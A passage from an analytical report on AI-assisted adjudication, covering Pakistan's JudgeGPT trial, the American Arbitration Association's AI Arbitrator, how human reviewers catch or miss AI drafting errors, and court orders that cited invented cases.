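The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* argues that the gains are probably a minimum, because GPT-4 predates today's reasoning models. A current model would certainly give better answers, but that does not make 6.3% a minimum, because the estimate for GPT-4 may be too high.

### The saving of $38.50 for every dollar

Mehmood and colleagues also estimate the value of the extra output. Without JudgeGPT, ten judges resolve 115 cases each a month, or 1,150 in total. With JudgeGPT, each judge resolves 153.5, so seven and a half judges could do the same work, which the researchers round up to eight. The court would save two annual salaries of $12,323 each and pay $624 a year to run JudgeGPT for the other eight judges. The net saving would be $24,022 a year, or $38.50 for each dollar spent on the tool. If the tool cost about three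 times as much to run, the net saving would still be $11.80 for each dollar spent.

No court has saved this money. Pakistan is short of judges and would presumably use any spare capacity to reduce its backlog, as it should. The running costs also leave out the staff who built the tool, assembled its library and supported its users.

JudgeGPT would be worth paying for even if the return were much smaller, as long as the judgments are no worse. If the true gain in speed per judge were only a tenth of the estimate, or a little over 3%, it would still save about $400 worth of a judge's time each year, compared with the $78 a year it costs to run the tool.

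### Whether the judgments were right

A judge can resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so the researchers looked for signs of falling quality. They first examined appeals to other judges within the district courts. On average, parties appealed in about 19 of every 1,000 resolved cases. In a district where 20% of judges had been trained, the estimated rate was about 0.17 per 1,000 lower, a change of less than 1% that was only weakly statistically significant.

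The extra cases do not seem to have led to unusually many appeals. This is only mildly reassuring, because appeal rates are a poor measure of mistakes. A party may accept a wrong decision because another round of litigation costs too much, or appeal a correct one to gain time. The share of judgments that higher courts overturn would be a more useful measure, but appeals in Pakistan are slow, and the researchers expect to wait several years for meaningful figures.

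A commercial detector classed about 15% of the text in the control group's judgments as AI-generated. The share was 8.5 percentage points higher for judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training. Their judgments were about as long and as readable as the control group's, but contained an estimated 2.9 fewer references to statutes and precedents per judgment than the control average of 7.4. That difference is not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large fall.

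To assess overall quality, the researchers had GPT-5-mini compare pairs of judgments by the same judge, one from before the course and one from after. It rated the later judgment better in 59% of pairs for judges with targeted training and in 42% for the control group. The difference is only weakly statistically significant, and it is not significant under a stricter test.

Two Pakistani lawyers graded 90 of the pairs without knowing which judgment came first. Leaving out ties, they agreed with each other 73.0% of the time and with GPT-5-mini 70.6% of the time. The closeness of these rates is a fair result for such a subjective task, but random choice would produce 50% agreement. Even when both lawyers preferred the same judgment, the model disagreed with them about a quarter of the time.

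The bigger problem is that the graders, both the lawyers and GPT-5-mini, worked only from the texts of the judgments. Each lawyer received two, usually about different disputes. The graders could assess whether a judgment was clear, set out its facts well and reasoned from them to a result, but not whether a witness had really said what the judgment claimed. If JudgeGPT left an inconvenient piece of evidence out of a summary and the judge relied on that summary, the judgment might well read better than before.

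The choice of judgments adds to the doubt. The researchers planned to use random samples from the academy, but judges instead submitted their own judgments as part of the course. Having just spent three weeks learning to improve their writing, they may well have handed in their best work. The quality comparison also covers only 259 judges.

The results on bias have the same limits. GPT-5-mini scored judgments from 0 to 3 for hostility to women and for relying on Islamic authority more than the case required. Neither score changed significantly, but the margin of error for bias against women includes an increase of more than half the control group's average. The scores also measure only the language of a judgment, so they would not detect a judge ruling against women more often in neutral prose.

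The trial found no clear sign that JudgeGPT made judgments worse, and a judge who can find a relevant precedent in a minute may well decide better than one who has no time to look. One judge in the trial, whose caseload has not dropped below 1,000 in more than a decade, used to spend hours searching for precedents. The judge now asks JudgeGPT to summarise a ten-page precedent and "give me the crux". Without an AI summary, a judge with that many cases might not read the precedent at all. But Geo News' *AI use in judicial rulings can lead to erroneous judgments* (2026) reports that Salahuddin Ahmed, a Pakistani barrister, warned that AI could produce wrong rulings, and the trial cannot show whether he is right.

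The first stage of the trial offers a better test of both speed and correctness. For about six months in 2024, 487 randomly chosen judges had JudgeGPT while 492 others who wanted it were still waiting. If the courts could count the cases each of these judges resolved, researchers could compare the two groups directly instead of comparing whole districts. Experienced lawyers could also read a random sample of judgments from both groups alongside the full case files, without knowing who had used AI, and check the findings against the evidence. This would be slow and expensive, but reviewing a few hundred files this way would tell researchers more about correctness than grading thousands of judgments on their prose.

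## AI-drafted awards reviewed by a human arbitrator

The AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body, proposes an outcome and drafts the award for a human arbitrator to revise. This is a larger role than JudgeGPT had in Pakistan, where judges chose what to ask it and in most conversations did not ask it to decide anything. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service opened on 3 November 2025. At first it took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents.

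Other arbitral bodies have been more cautious. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm briefing, notes that several, including Ciarb, have issued guidance on using AI as an aid. It also notes that the AI Arbitrator goes further than the tools this guidance covers.

### From claim to award

The American Arbitration Association amended its rules for the service in February 2026. A case now goes through these steps:

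1. The claimant outlines the dispute online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fee and the human arbitrator's pay.
2. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back. If the parties' contract already requires arbitration with the association, the case moves to the ordinary procedure.
3. The claimant files its arguments and evidence, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies. Each has ten business days. A respondent with a counterclaim pays another $2,500 and gets a final reply.
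4. The software summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. It then produces an overview of the case with the key issues and a timeline, and the parties can comment on that too.
5. The software prepares summaries of the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit, and then an analysis of each issue, on which the arbitrator can give feedback.
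6. The software drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, then signs and issues it within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The parties never see the analysis in step 5 or the draft in step 6. Once they have the award, they can ask the arbitrator to correct a typing or calculation error, but not to reconsider the decision.

Step 2 protects the respondent well, because the respondent can refuse after learning what the claim is about. The respondent's final reply in step 3 is new. Under the American Arbitration Association's original rules, the claimant had the last word on both its own claim and the counterclaim.

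### What the software learned from

The American Arbitration Association built its AI arbitrator with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. The association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) reports that they trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025), by the lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, puts the number at about 1,400 cases, all decided on documents.

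"Trained" could mean that engineers used past awards to adjust the model itself, or that they left the model alone and used the awards to write and test its instructions. The association does not specify in its announcements which method the engineers used. McKinsey describes turning the arbitrators' ways of assessing evidence and breaking down claims into "prompts and agents", which sounds more like the second.

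The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls the design a multi-agent architecture, meaning that separate AI components handle separate parts of a job. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* adds that the system uses retrieval-augmented generation and works from defined sets of documents.

The association also describes the training material as "actual arbitrator reasoning", but awards in documents-only cases contain little reasoning. Bates and Torres-Fowler call them "skeletal" in Er, Smiley and colleagues' *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (2025), a collection of comments from lawyers and a construction expert. A short award might record that an arbitrator allowed $9,000 of a $14,000 repair claim, but not why. The system could learn the reasons only from the rest of the case file or from the experts' labels.

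Past awards may also contain biases. Daniel Guadalupe, another contributor to the collection, asks whether the software would copy a tendency to favour homeowners over contractors. That tendency may reflect many American states' strong consumer protection laws rather than prejudice. But it would be a mistake to repeat it in a dispute between two businesses, where those laws may not apply. The association says it has found and corrected biases, according to Akin Gump, but the firm's briefing includes no test results.

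### A $60,000 invoice

Suppose the builder and the café are in the United States and the builder claims $60,000 for the refit. The café counterclaims $18,000, made up of $14,000 to replace the cracked floor and $4,000 for the extractor fan that the builder never fitted. The contract turns out to include the fan. The file also contains three documents about the floor:

- an email in which the builder warns that the thin tiles the café has chosen may crack
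- a later email in which the builder offers to "come back and sort the floor"
- another firm's $14,000 estimate for a new floor, of which $5,000 is for thicker, better tiles

Suppose the software's summary of the café's case covers the floor but leaves out the fan. The café's owner knows what the café has claimed and will probably notice at once, and correcting the summary could save the café $4,000. This is an advantage over the AI summaries that Rodriguez tested in Texas or that judges in Pakistan request. In those cases the parties may not know that a summary exists, and if they don't, they cannot point out what it omits.

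Suppose the summary accurately records the builder's offer to fix the floor, and both sides confirm it. When the software later analyses the dispute, it treats the offer as an admission that the builder laid the tiles badly. The builder could have explained that it was only trying to keep a customer happy, but the builder never sees the analysis. By the time it reads the award, the arbitrator can no longer change the decision.

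The same confirmed summaries could lead to three different awards, all of which deduct $4,000 for the fan:

| Finding about the floor | Deducted for the floor | Builder receives |
|---|---|---|
| The builder admitted bad work and owes the whole estimate (the AI draft) | $14,000 | $42,000 |
| The builder did bad work, but the café should pay for the better tiles | $9,000 | $47,000 |
| The tiles cracked because they were thin, as the builder had warned | $0 | $56,000 |

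The parties' check has other limits. The café has little reason to correct a summary that makes its case sound stronger than it is. An owner without a lawyer may not realise that a missing detail matters, such as the date the café first complained. And if the café never argued that the builder should have refused to lay such thin tiles, an accurate summary will not include that argument.

Letting the parties comment on the analysis would help. In the collection, three lawyers at Winston & Strawn suggest that disclosing the draft, or at least the software's role and rationale, may be warranted in complex cases. Inviting comments would take longer, and the losing side would probably use them to reargue its whole case. A right to a short reply, limited to errors about the evidence, might be a reasonable compromise. In the example, the builder would need only a sentence or two to explain its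 offer.

### What the arbitrator has to check again

When the parties confirm a summary, they agree only on what each side has argued. The arbitrator still has to decide whether the builder's offer was an admission, whether the thin tiles caused the cracks, and whether the estimate is fair.

The arbitrator needs to read the whole file, because checking only the documents that the draft cites won't reveal what it left out. The draft would cite the builder's offer, and the arbitrator would find that the builder did make it. But if the draft ignores the earlier warning about thin tiles, which matters just as much, no citation will lead the arbitrator to it.

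Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath, who also contributed to the collection, doubt that this saves much time or money. Arbitrators who rely on the draft without reviewing the evidence will probably make more mistakes, and if they review all the evidence themselves, the draft may not save anything.

In small cases, though, an arbitrator can save time without skipping any evidence. If an arbitrator would normally spend six hours reading a file and four hours writing the award, a draft that cuts the writing to one hour reduces the total time by 30%, and the arbitrator still reads every page. The fees also seem high enough to pay for the arbitrator's time. At an assumed $400 an hour, the $5,000 that the builder and the café pay between them would cover 12 and a half hours, before the association takes its share. The saving would shrink if the arbitrator had to rewrite the draft, or if the file had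 thousands of pages.

The five-day deadline is more worrying. An arbitrator can read the evidence as it comes in, but one who waits for the parties' comments has a working week to edit the issues, review the analysis and test the draft, probably alongside other work. The association can extend the deadline only in "unusual and exceptional circumstances", which should include having to rewrite a draft.

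*The AI Arbitrator*, an essay on the American Arbitration Association's website, responds to the fear that arbitrators will simply approve the drafts. It predicts that they will be "extra vigilant" because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may well be true of the first few dozen awards, but it is a weak reason to expect the same care with the thousandth.

Bates and Torres-Fowler wrote in December 2025 that fewer than ten arbitrators were available to review the drafts. The American Arbitration Association's main web page for the service, *AI Arbitrator*, now lists 17. One of them, Mike Pipkin, helped test the system in 2025. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, he recalls that the developers used the testers' feedback week after week, and that their care turned scepticism into trust. Reviewers like Pipkin probably know the system's weaknesses better than anyone else, but they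 may also be more inclined to believe that the developers have fixed them.

The software also chooses which arbitrator will review its draft. If a party objects, for example because the arbitrator seems biased, the association removes that arbitrator and the software picks another. The rules do not specify how the software chooses. If it favoured arbitrators who finish quickly, it might favour those who change the draft least, so random selection among qualified arbitrators would be safer.

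Even so, the association has kept a person involved in every case, whereas the company behind Arbitrus planned to phase out human review. Lawyers in the collection expect the human signature to make courts more willing to enforce the awards.

### Why the service avoids witnesses

Bates and Torres-Fowler explain in Law360 that documents-only construction disputes were a good place to start because the sums are usually small, the contracts follow familiar patterns, and ordinary arbitration can cost too much to be worthwhile. The association also had many past cases without testimony.

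Those past cases are useful because everything the arbitrator relied on should be in the file. Bail risk scores, by contrast, left out things judges learned in the courtroom. If the association had trained its software on cases with hearings, many awards would have depended on testimony the software never received, and it might have learned to link the results to the wrong evidence.

In the AI Arbitrator process, the parties lose the chance to question each other, and both the software and the arbitrator may consider only what the parties have submitted. Suppose the café's owner says the builder promised the fan over the phone, and the builder denies it. At a hearing, an arbitrator could ask each of them when the call took place and why nobody mentioned it in later emails.

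AI may still have to decide whom to believe when the evidence is all in writing, because written accounts can contradict each other. The essay on the association's website is too optimistic in dismissing this concern on the grounds that there are no live witnesses. The rules allow written statements, so the builder and the café's owner could each file an account of the phone call, and the software would have to favour one or treat the point as unproven. Richman and Sabbath doubt that it can judge how much weight to give contradictory or unreliable documents.

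Human arbitrators have the same problem in ordinary documents-only cases, so it comes more from the format than from the AI. A party whose case depends on a conversation would do better to refuse this process and ask for a hearing.

The service now also covers documents-only commercial disputes, according to its web page. Bates and Torres-Fowler had warned that it would be hard to find other groups of cases suitable for training. Good results on construction invoices would not show that the system handles commercial disputes equally well, because these range from unpaid software bills to broken supply agreements.

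Gorer (2026) worries in *AI Arbitration* about a two-tier system in which large disputes get careful human attention and small ones go to AI. But small disputes already get less attention, and some never reach an arbitrator because arbitration costs too much. A builder who would otherwise write off a debt would be better off with a decent AI draft that a human reviews carefully. The worry is more serious if companies pressure customers or small suppliers into agreeing to the process.

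### Projected savings and missing results

The American Arbitration Association's information sheet *AI Arbitrator* (2025), published before the service opened, reported that "early testing" showed cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less. More than a year later, the service's web page gives the same figures but attributes them to "early results from the AI Arbitrator", and elsewhere it puts the cost saving at 35–45%. These figures should still count as projections, because the association had the main ones before it took its first case and does not say how many cases they now cover.

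Other estimates from the association differ. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that the association expected to save 20–35% of the time and 30–50% of the cost. Akin Gump reports that it projected 30 to 45 days for a case that would normally take 60 to 75. That is a reduction of 40% (from 75 days to 45) to 50% (from 60 to 30), about twice the 20–25% on the website.

The service's deadlines also allow much more than 45 days. If the builder and the café use all their time, the response, the two main submissions and the two replies take 50 business days, and the award takes another five. That is 77 calendar days, not counting extensions or the time for checking the summaries. Without a counterclaim, the total is 63 days. Each submission deadline runs from the previous filing, so parties who file early can finish much sooner. Whether an award arrives within 45 days therefore depends more on how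 quickly the parties work than on how quickly the software does.

As of early December 2026, the association had not published how many cases the service had decided, how often arbitrators changed the draft, or how many parties complained. The only sign of a completed case is a mention of a "first official case" in Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), an AI-assisted article that gives no details. The service may well have had few cases, because both sides must agree to use it.

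The American Arbitration Association probably has some of this information already, since its *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration’s Future* says that it compares the system's outcomes with those of experienced human arbitrators. Publishing the rate of agreement would help parties decide whether to use the service, even if the association had to keep the cases confidential.

The share of drafts that arbitrators change would be harder to interpret. If they changed only 5%, the drafts might be excellent, or the arbitrators might not be reading them closely. To tell the difference, the association could ask a second arbitrator to decide a random sample of the files without seeing the drafts. If the second arbitrator often awarded a very different sum, that would suggest the first arbitrators were not checking the drafts closely enough.

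A simple comparison of speed and cost with ordinary arbitration could also mislead. Parties who agree to use the AI Arbitrator probably have simpler disputes and are more willing to cooperate, so their cases might finish sooner even without AI. A randomised trial like Dane County's, limited to parties who have agreed to the service, would give a fairer comparison.

### Practising against the software

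The association also offers a Resolution Simulator based on the AI Arbitrator. According to the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, one party uses the simulator alone to get a simulated, non-binding decision. No human arbitrator issues the result. A builder could use it to learn that its case about the floor is weak, then settle before paying lawyers to argue it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the association also hopes the simulator will make people less sceptical of the AI Arbitrator.

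The simulator could also give experienced parties an advantage. In the collection, Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers predict that parties will build "shadow" models that imitate the AI Arbitrator and use them to test and improve their arguments. The simulator that the association now sells is close to such a model. A contractor with dozens of disputes a year could rewrite its submissions until the simulated decisions favored it, while a café in its first dispute might not know that the simulator exists.

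The contractor's advantage would be smaller in a real case, because the other side also files evidence and a human arbitrator reviews the draft. The association could reduce that advantage further by giving both parties in every AI Arbitrator case the same number of free simulations. It could also check whether parties who used the simulator win more often than similar parties who did not.

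## When human review catches errors and when it does not

An arbitrator who reviews an AI draft can correct a mistake, miss it, or change something that was already right. Whether the review makes decisions more accurate depends on how often each of these happens:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Here e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. So e(1 − d) is the rate of errors that survive the review, and (1 − e)f is the rate of errors that the reviewer adds.

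Suppose AI drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 80 of them wrong. A careful reviewer corrects 48 of the 80 but introduces errors into about nine of the 920 good drafts, which leaves about 41 wrong decisions. A hurried reviewer corrects only 16 and also introduces about nine errors, which leaves about 73. The table adds two more cases. All the values are illustrative.

| Reviewer | e | d | f | Final error rate |
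|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8% | 60% | 1% | 4.1% |
| Hurried | 8% | 20% | 1% | 7.3% |
| Changes one draft in ten at random | 8% | 10% | 10% | 16.4% |
| Hurried, with a better AI | 2% | 20% | 1% | 2.6% |

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which means e × d must be larger than (1 − e) × f. In the last row, the hurried reviewer introduces more than they correct, raising the error rate from 2% to 2.6%. As models improve, there are fewer errors to catch, and the reviewer's own mistakes matter more.

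The Los Angeles trial gives a rough idea of f. The students corrected most of the tool's roughly 106 mistakes but still finished with about 91. They must therefore have made mistakes on at least 38 points that the tool had got right, or about 3% of those points. At that rate, the hurried reviewer in the example would raise the error rate from 8% to 9.2%.

### How a reviewer misses an error

The simplest explanation for missed errors is automation bias, in which the reviewer trusts the machine and hardly checks its output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when prescribing software wrongly warned that a drug did not suit a patient.

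A reviewer who does check can still be affected by anchoring, which means starting from the first answer one sees and adjusting it too little. A judge who read the café's file alone might deduct £500 for the tiles. After reading a draft that deducts £1,500, the same judge might settle on £1,200 and believe they had decided independently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several studies of anchoring in judges and jurors, and Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* mentions one that found anchoring among 167 US federal magistrate judges.

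Starting from a finished AI draft also removes the check that comes from writing the reasons oneself. Quebec's Court of Appeal once observed that adjudicators often discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. The Quebec Superior Court repeated the point in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a decision about an award that cited invented cases. An arbitrator who starts with fluent reasons for the wrong result may never have the difficulty writing that would have revealed the error.

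A draft can also quote its sources accurately and still leave out something important. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that the court gave 22 judges nine AI assistants and tested each assistant with ten questions. The family law assistant, which reproduces passages from an internal handbook, quoted its source accurately every time, but only four of its ten answers were complete. The criminal law assistant also quoted accurately every time, and half its answers were complete. A judge who checked every quotation would have found nothing wrong with the incomplete answers. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, and the person who wrote them also judged the answers.

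Time pressure probably makes reviewers more likely to miss evidence that the software left out. Reviewers with only a few minutes for each file, like the attorneys in Los Angeles, can check the passages the software cites but cannot read everything else. Searching for missing evidence is slow and usually finds nothing, so it is easy to skip.

Reviewers may also lose skill over time. Some judges in the Quebec pilot worried that they would come to rely on the assistants and check less carefully, and the court recommended tracking this. The 14-week pilot was too short to show whether they were right. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), Rodriguez, the Texas judge who tested AI on an election case, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided a case in an area of law he knows particularly well. A new judge who has always started from AI drafts may never learn any area that well.

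### Wrong advice, before and after a first view

Agudo and colleagues tested whether people resist bad advice better if they form their own view first. In one experiment, 150 people from Spain read three short criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

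About half the participants rated each defendant's guilt as high, medium or low before they saw the AI's rating. The others saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own.

In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right rating, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong advice. But when the people who judged first then saw the advice and had to confirm or change it, their accuracy fell to 43.2%. The other group had scored 34.2% on the same task, a difference that could easily be chance.

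Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong advice, while 58 gave the right answer. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. A judge who would have awarded the builder £8,000 could compromise in the same way if the draft proposes £6,500. An award of £7,250 may feel sensible, although no evidence supports that figure. In the formula, d should therefore exclude errors that the reviewer notices but does not correct.

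In a larger experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries rated guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases with clearer evidence. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. When the statements in those cases pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's advice rated guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 among people who saw the wrong advice first. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. After both groups had considered the advice, they did about equally badly, with 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others getting all three cases right.

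Judging first therefore protected people's initial view but not their final decision. Other experiments that Agudo and colleagues cite are more encouraging. In one, people choosing ingredients for a meal did better when they answered before seeing wrong AI advice, and they followed that advice less. In another, people assessing pretrial risk were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the advice.

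None of these participants had a judge's training, wrote reasons or had to answer for the result. An experienced judge who has written down a view might hold to it more firmly than a volunteer who has just clicked a button. But Agudo and colleagues deliberately used easy cases, and real disputes leave more room for doubt.

### Help that keeps the reader in the document

The form of assistance may matter as much as its timing. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested two forms on 206 law students. Each student read three legal complaints, the documents that start American lawsuits, and answered detailed questions about them. The researchers randomly gave the students a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both, or neither.

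Students with only the highlighting took just under 16 minutes on average, about 30% less than the 22 minutes for students without AI. The summary alone saved no significant time, and the two together helped less than highlighting alone. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group, with no significant differences.

The software produced the highlighting as a by-product of writing the summary. The more a word had influenced the summary, the darker its shading. Highlighting seems a promising way to help reviewers because they are still reading the original document and can notice an unshaded sentence. With a summary, they might not read the document at all.

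The comparison put summaries at a disadvantage, though. A student could not tell which state a debt collector's address was in from one sentence saying that the collector had misled the plaintiff. A page-long summary with links might have saved time. The students also did the work in 2022, with software much weaker than today's.

Nielsen and colleagues chose complaints only from the 58 out of 100 whose summaries two lawyers had both rated good enough to publish. The experiment therefore shows that good highlighting can speed up reading, but not whether readers notice when the AI highlights the wrong passages. Two of the four authors worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, under an agreement that guaranteed academic freedom.

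More recent trials have involved sitting judges, but they do not show how many errors judges catch. In the Pakistani trial, judges with access to JudgeGPT used it in their own work, and nobody planted errors in its answers to test whether they noticed. The Quebec pilot, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, had no control group. The court had also set its AI assistants to refuse requests for draft judgments, so the pilot could not test how well judges review a draft.

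The Superior Court of Québec documented fewer than ten hallucinations across the pilot's 893 sessions and its own tests, but this count includes only those that somebody noticed. In one test, the assistant that corrects citations invented an author's first name. Users gave that assistant a 90.9% approval rating, and the court's report suggests that they may not notice such rare failures. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, nine agreed that the answers needed significant checking before use and four disagreed. None reported that AI had influenced a decision, but a judge who had anchored on an AI suggestion might not know it.

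### Why people override some advice and follow the rest

Evidence that people override machines too often seems to conflict with evidence that people trust machines too much. Bail commissioners in Dane County departed from the risk tool's advice in about a quarter of hearings. Agudo and colleagues report that officials using RisCanvi in Catalonia disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. RisCanvi predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, yet only about two in ten of those it rates as high risk do.

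The Catalan figures do not prove that officials are careless. The 3.2% covers all ratings, including low ones that may be mostly right, and a group in which two in ten reoffend may still be riskier than average. But the process favours agreement, because an official can confirm a rating by clicking a button and needs a second person's approval to change it. In Dane County, a commissioner had the defendant in the room and could freely ignore the advice. People probably override a tool more often when doing so is easy and when they have information the tool lacks. Overriding a drafted award takes much more work than rejecting a rating or a piece of advice.

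The same reviewer can also override too many correct drafts and too few wrong ones. In the table, the reviewer who changes drafts at random alters 100 out of 1,000 but leaves 90% of the AI's errors in place, while the careful reviewer alters about 57. A high override rate is therefore not a sign of good review unless the overrides fall on the errors.

Reviewers may override the answers they dislike rather than the ones that are wrong. In one experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, people followed an algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Such a reviewer would keep the algorithm's errors when they matched a prejudice and change its correct answers when they did not.

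### Decisions that cited cases nobody can find

In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Both judges explained what happened in letters to the federal courts' administrative office. These letters are primary records of the main facts, but they are the judges' own accounts.

Neals (2025) explains that a law school intern in New Jersey used ChatGPT for legal research in a securities case. Judge Neals's policy banned this, but staff had heard it only by word of mouth. On 30 June, the court mistakenly issued an early draft of the opinion that had not gone through the office's usual reviews, which include a citation check. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) reports that the draft contained case quotations that did not exist. Defence lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. Neals then withdrew the opinion,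 put the AI policy in writing and strengthened the review process.

In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order issued on 20 July. Wingate (2025) writes that this was also an early draft that had skipped the usual review. The defendants asked for corrections, and the court replaced the order on 23 July. A second clerk must now review every draft independently before the judge receives it, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases to the final draft. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists the errors in this order together with those in the other judge's order, including misquoted state law, people who did not appear in the case and fake quotations attributed to defendants.

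The usual reviews never took place in these cases, so they are not examples of reviewers reading a draft and missing its invented content. The office procedures failed to stop an unreviewed draft from going out, and it is unclear from either letter whether the judge had read it first. A filing system that blocked an order until a named person had confirmed the review would address this more directly than a general reminder to be careful. On 31 July, after both orders, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) issued interim guidance recommending that users verify all AI output.

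In August 2025, a sole arbitrator in Quebec dismissed a care provider's claim, estimated at $1,225,000, because it had missed a deadline for giving notice of the dispute. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the award relied exclusively on invented and irrelevant authorities. The claimants challenged it in November, and the Quebec Superior Court set it aside the following April. The false references suggested that the arbitrator had used AI, but the judgment's account of the facts does not name a tool or describe how the arbitrator checked the award.

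The court rejected a separate argument that the result itself was contrary to public policy, noting that the Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement. The arbitrator may therefore have reached a defensible result using invented support. An error rate that counted only wrong outcomes could miss an award like this one, even though the losing party received reasons that nobody could rely on.

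Much less is known about the Quebec court ruling that made news in March 2026. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the newspaper La Presse found that the ruling cited nonexistent case law. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* describes it as a commercial fraud judgment of more than $120 million. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the ruling cites fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions, but nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. In its pilot report, the Superior Court declines to comment because of the appeal and notes only that the ruling came before the pilot. The public record therefore does not establish whether anyone used AI, who used which tool, or which check failed.

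In all four cases, a party challenged the faulty text after the decision came out. Each of these parties had a reason to check the citations and had lawyers who could do it. A tenant without a lawyer might assume that a case cited in a court order exists, so other errors have probably gone unnoticed.

### What each safeguard can catch

Experiments support forming a provisional view before seeing the AI's advice, though the benefit may disappear once the adjudicator reads wrong advice. Writing the view down should help. A judge might record "£8,000, no deduction for tiles, because the builder warned about them" before opening the AI's draft, and then have to identify the evidence that justifies any change. The judge should also keep that view out of the request to the AI. Schlegel warns in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that if a prompt signals a conclusion, the tool tends to build an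 argument for it. Agudo and colleagues would also have a third person or a committee settle disagreements between the human and the AI. That seems worthwhile when a long prison sentence is at stake, but too expensive for most disputes over unpaid invoices.

Opening every cited source would have exposed the invented authorities in the American orders and the Quebec award. The check has to use something other than the model. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) describes a South African judge who could find only two of the nine cases that a party's lawyers had cited. The judge tested ChatGPT by asking about one of the missing cases, and it wrongly confirmed that the case existed and was relevant. Ordinary software can check whether a case exists in a legal database, which leaves the judge time to read the case and decide whether it supports the point. At three minutes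 each, checking 20 cases would take an hour. Even then, the judge would not find cases that the draft should have cited but did not.

Reviewers can find missing evidence only by reading the record. The support for this is indirect but fairly strong. The accurate but incomplete answers in Quebec show that checking quotations is not enough, and law students who audited files in Los Angeles found defects that the court's much quicker review had missed. How much a judge has to read depends on the task. In another South African case that Mawson reports, a judge had ChatGPT match a car buyer's payments against the bank's ledger, disclosed this, and confirmed having checked the result. A judge can check for missing payments by going through a list, but has to read months of emails about cracked tiles because there is no such list to check against.

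Logging changes does not catch errors by itself, and the trials in Los Angeles, Pakistan and Quebec did not test whether it makes reviewers more careful. A log would be most useful if it contained the judge's provisional view, the AI draft and the final decision. A court could then see how often judges moved towards the draft and whether they gave a reason. A log of edits alone would not show whether a judge had changed their mind before editing the draft.

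Seeding test errors means planting known mistakes in drafts and counting how many of them reviewers find. This measures d directly, and leaving other drafts correct lets the court measure f. Agudo and colleagues used a similar method with fictitious cases. A court could use closed files so that no planted error reached a real party. By a standard statistical calculation, about two dozen planted errors in each group would give it a good chance of distinguishing reviewers who catch 60% from reviewers who catch 20%. The planted errors should include omissions as well as fake citations, since a reviewer who is good at finding one may be poor at finding the other. The court should also repeat the test when the software changes. During the Quebec project, an update to the underlying model altered the assistants' behaviour enough that the court had to retest all of them before launch.

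Audits of finished decisions can find mistakes that seeded tests, which use deliberately planted errors, don't include, and they have already proved useful in Los Angeles. But wrong decisions are rare, so audits need large samples. To distinguish a final error rate of 4.1% from one of 7.3%, a court would need to audit roughly 800 decisions from each group. It could run small seeded tests every few months and save larger audits for decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. Auditors should decide each file before they see the AI's draft or the original result, because otherwise they may anchor on the mistake they are looking for.

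## What courts allow judges to hand to AI

Nearly all court rules on AI require judges to check the software's output and make the decision themselves, but they differ on which tasks judges may hand over. The table sorts three sets of rules by the six levels of involvement. Those from Quebec and from England and Wales are guidance for judges. The European Union instead regulates the software and classes some of it as "high-risk", which means it is allowed but its suppliers and users have extra duties.

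| Level | England and Wales | Quebec | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical work | Potentially useful | Allowed if unrelated to judicial reasoning | Not high-risk |
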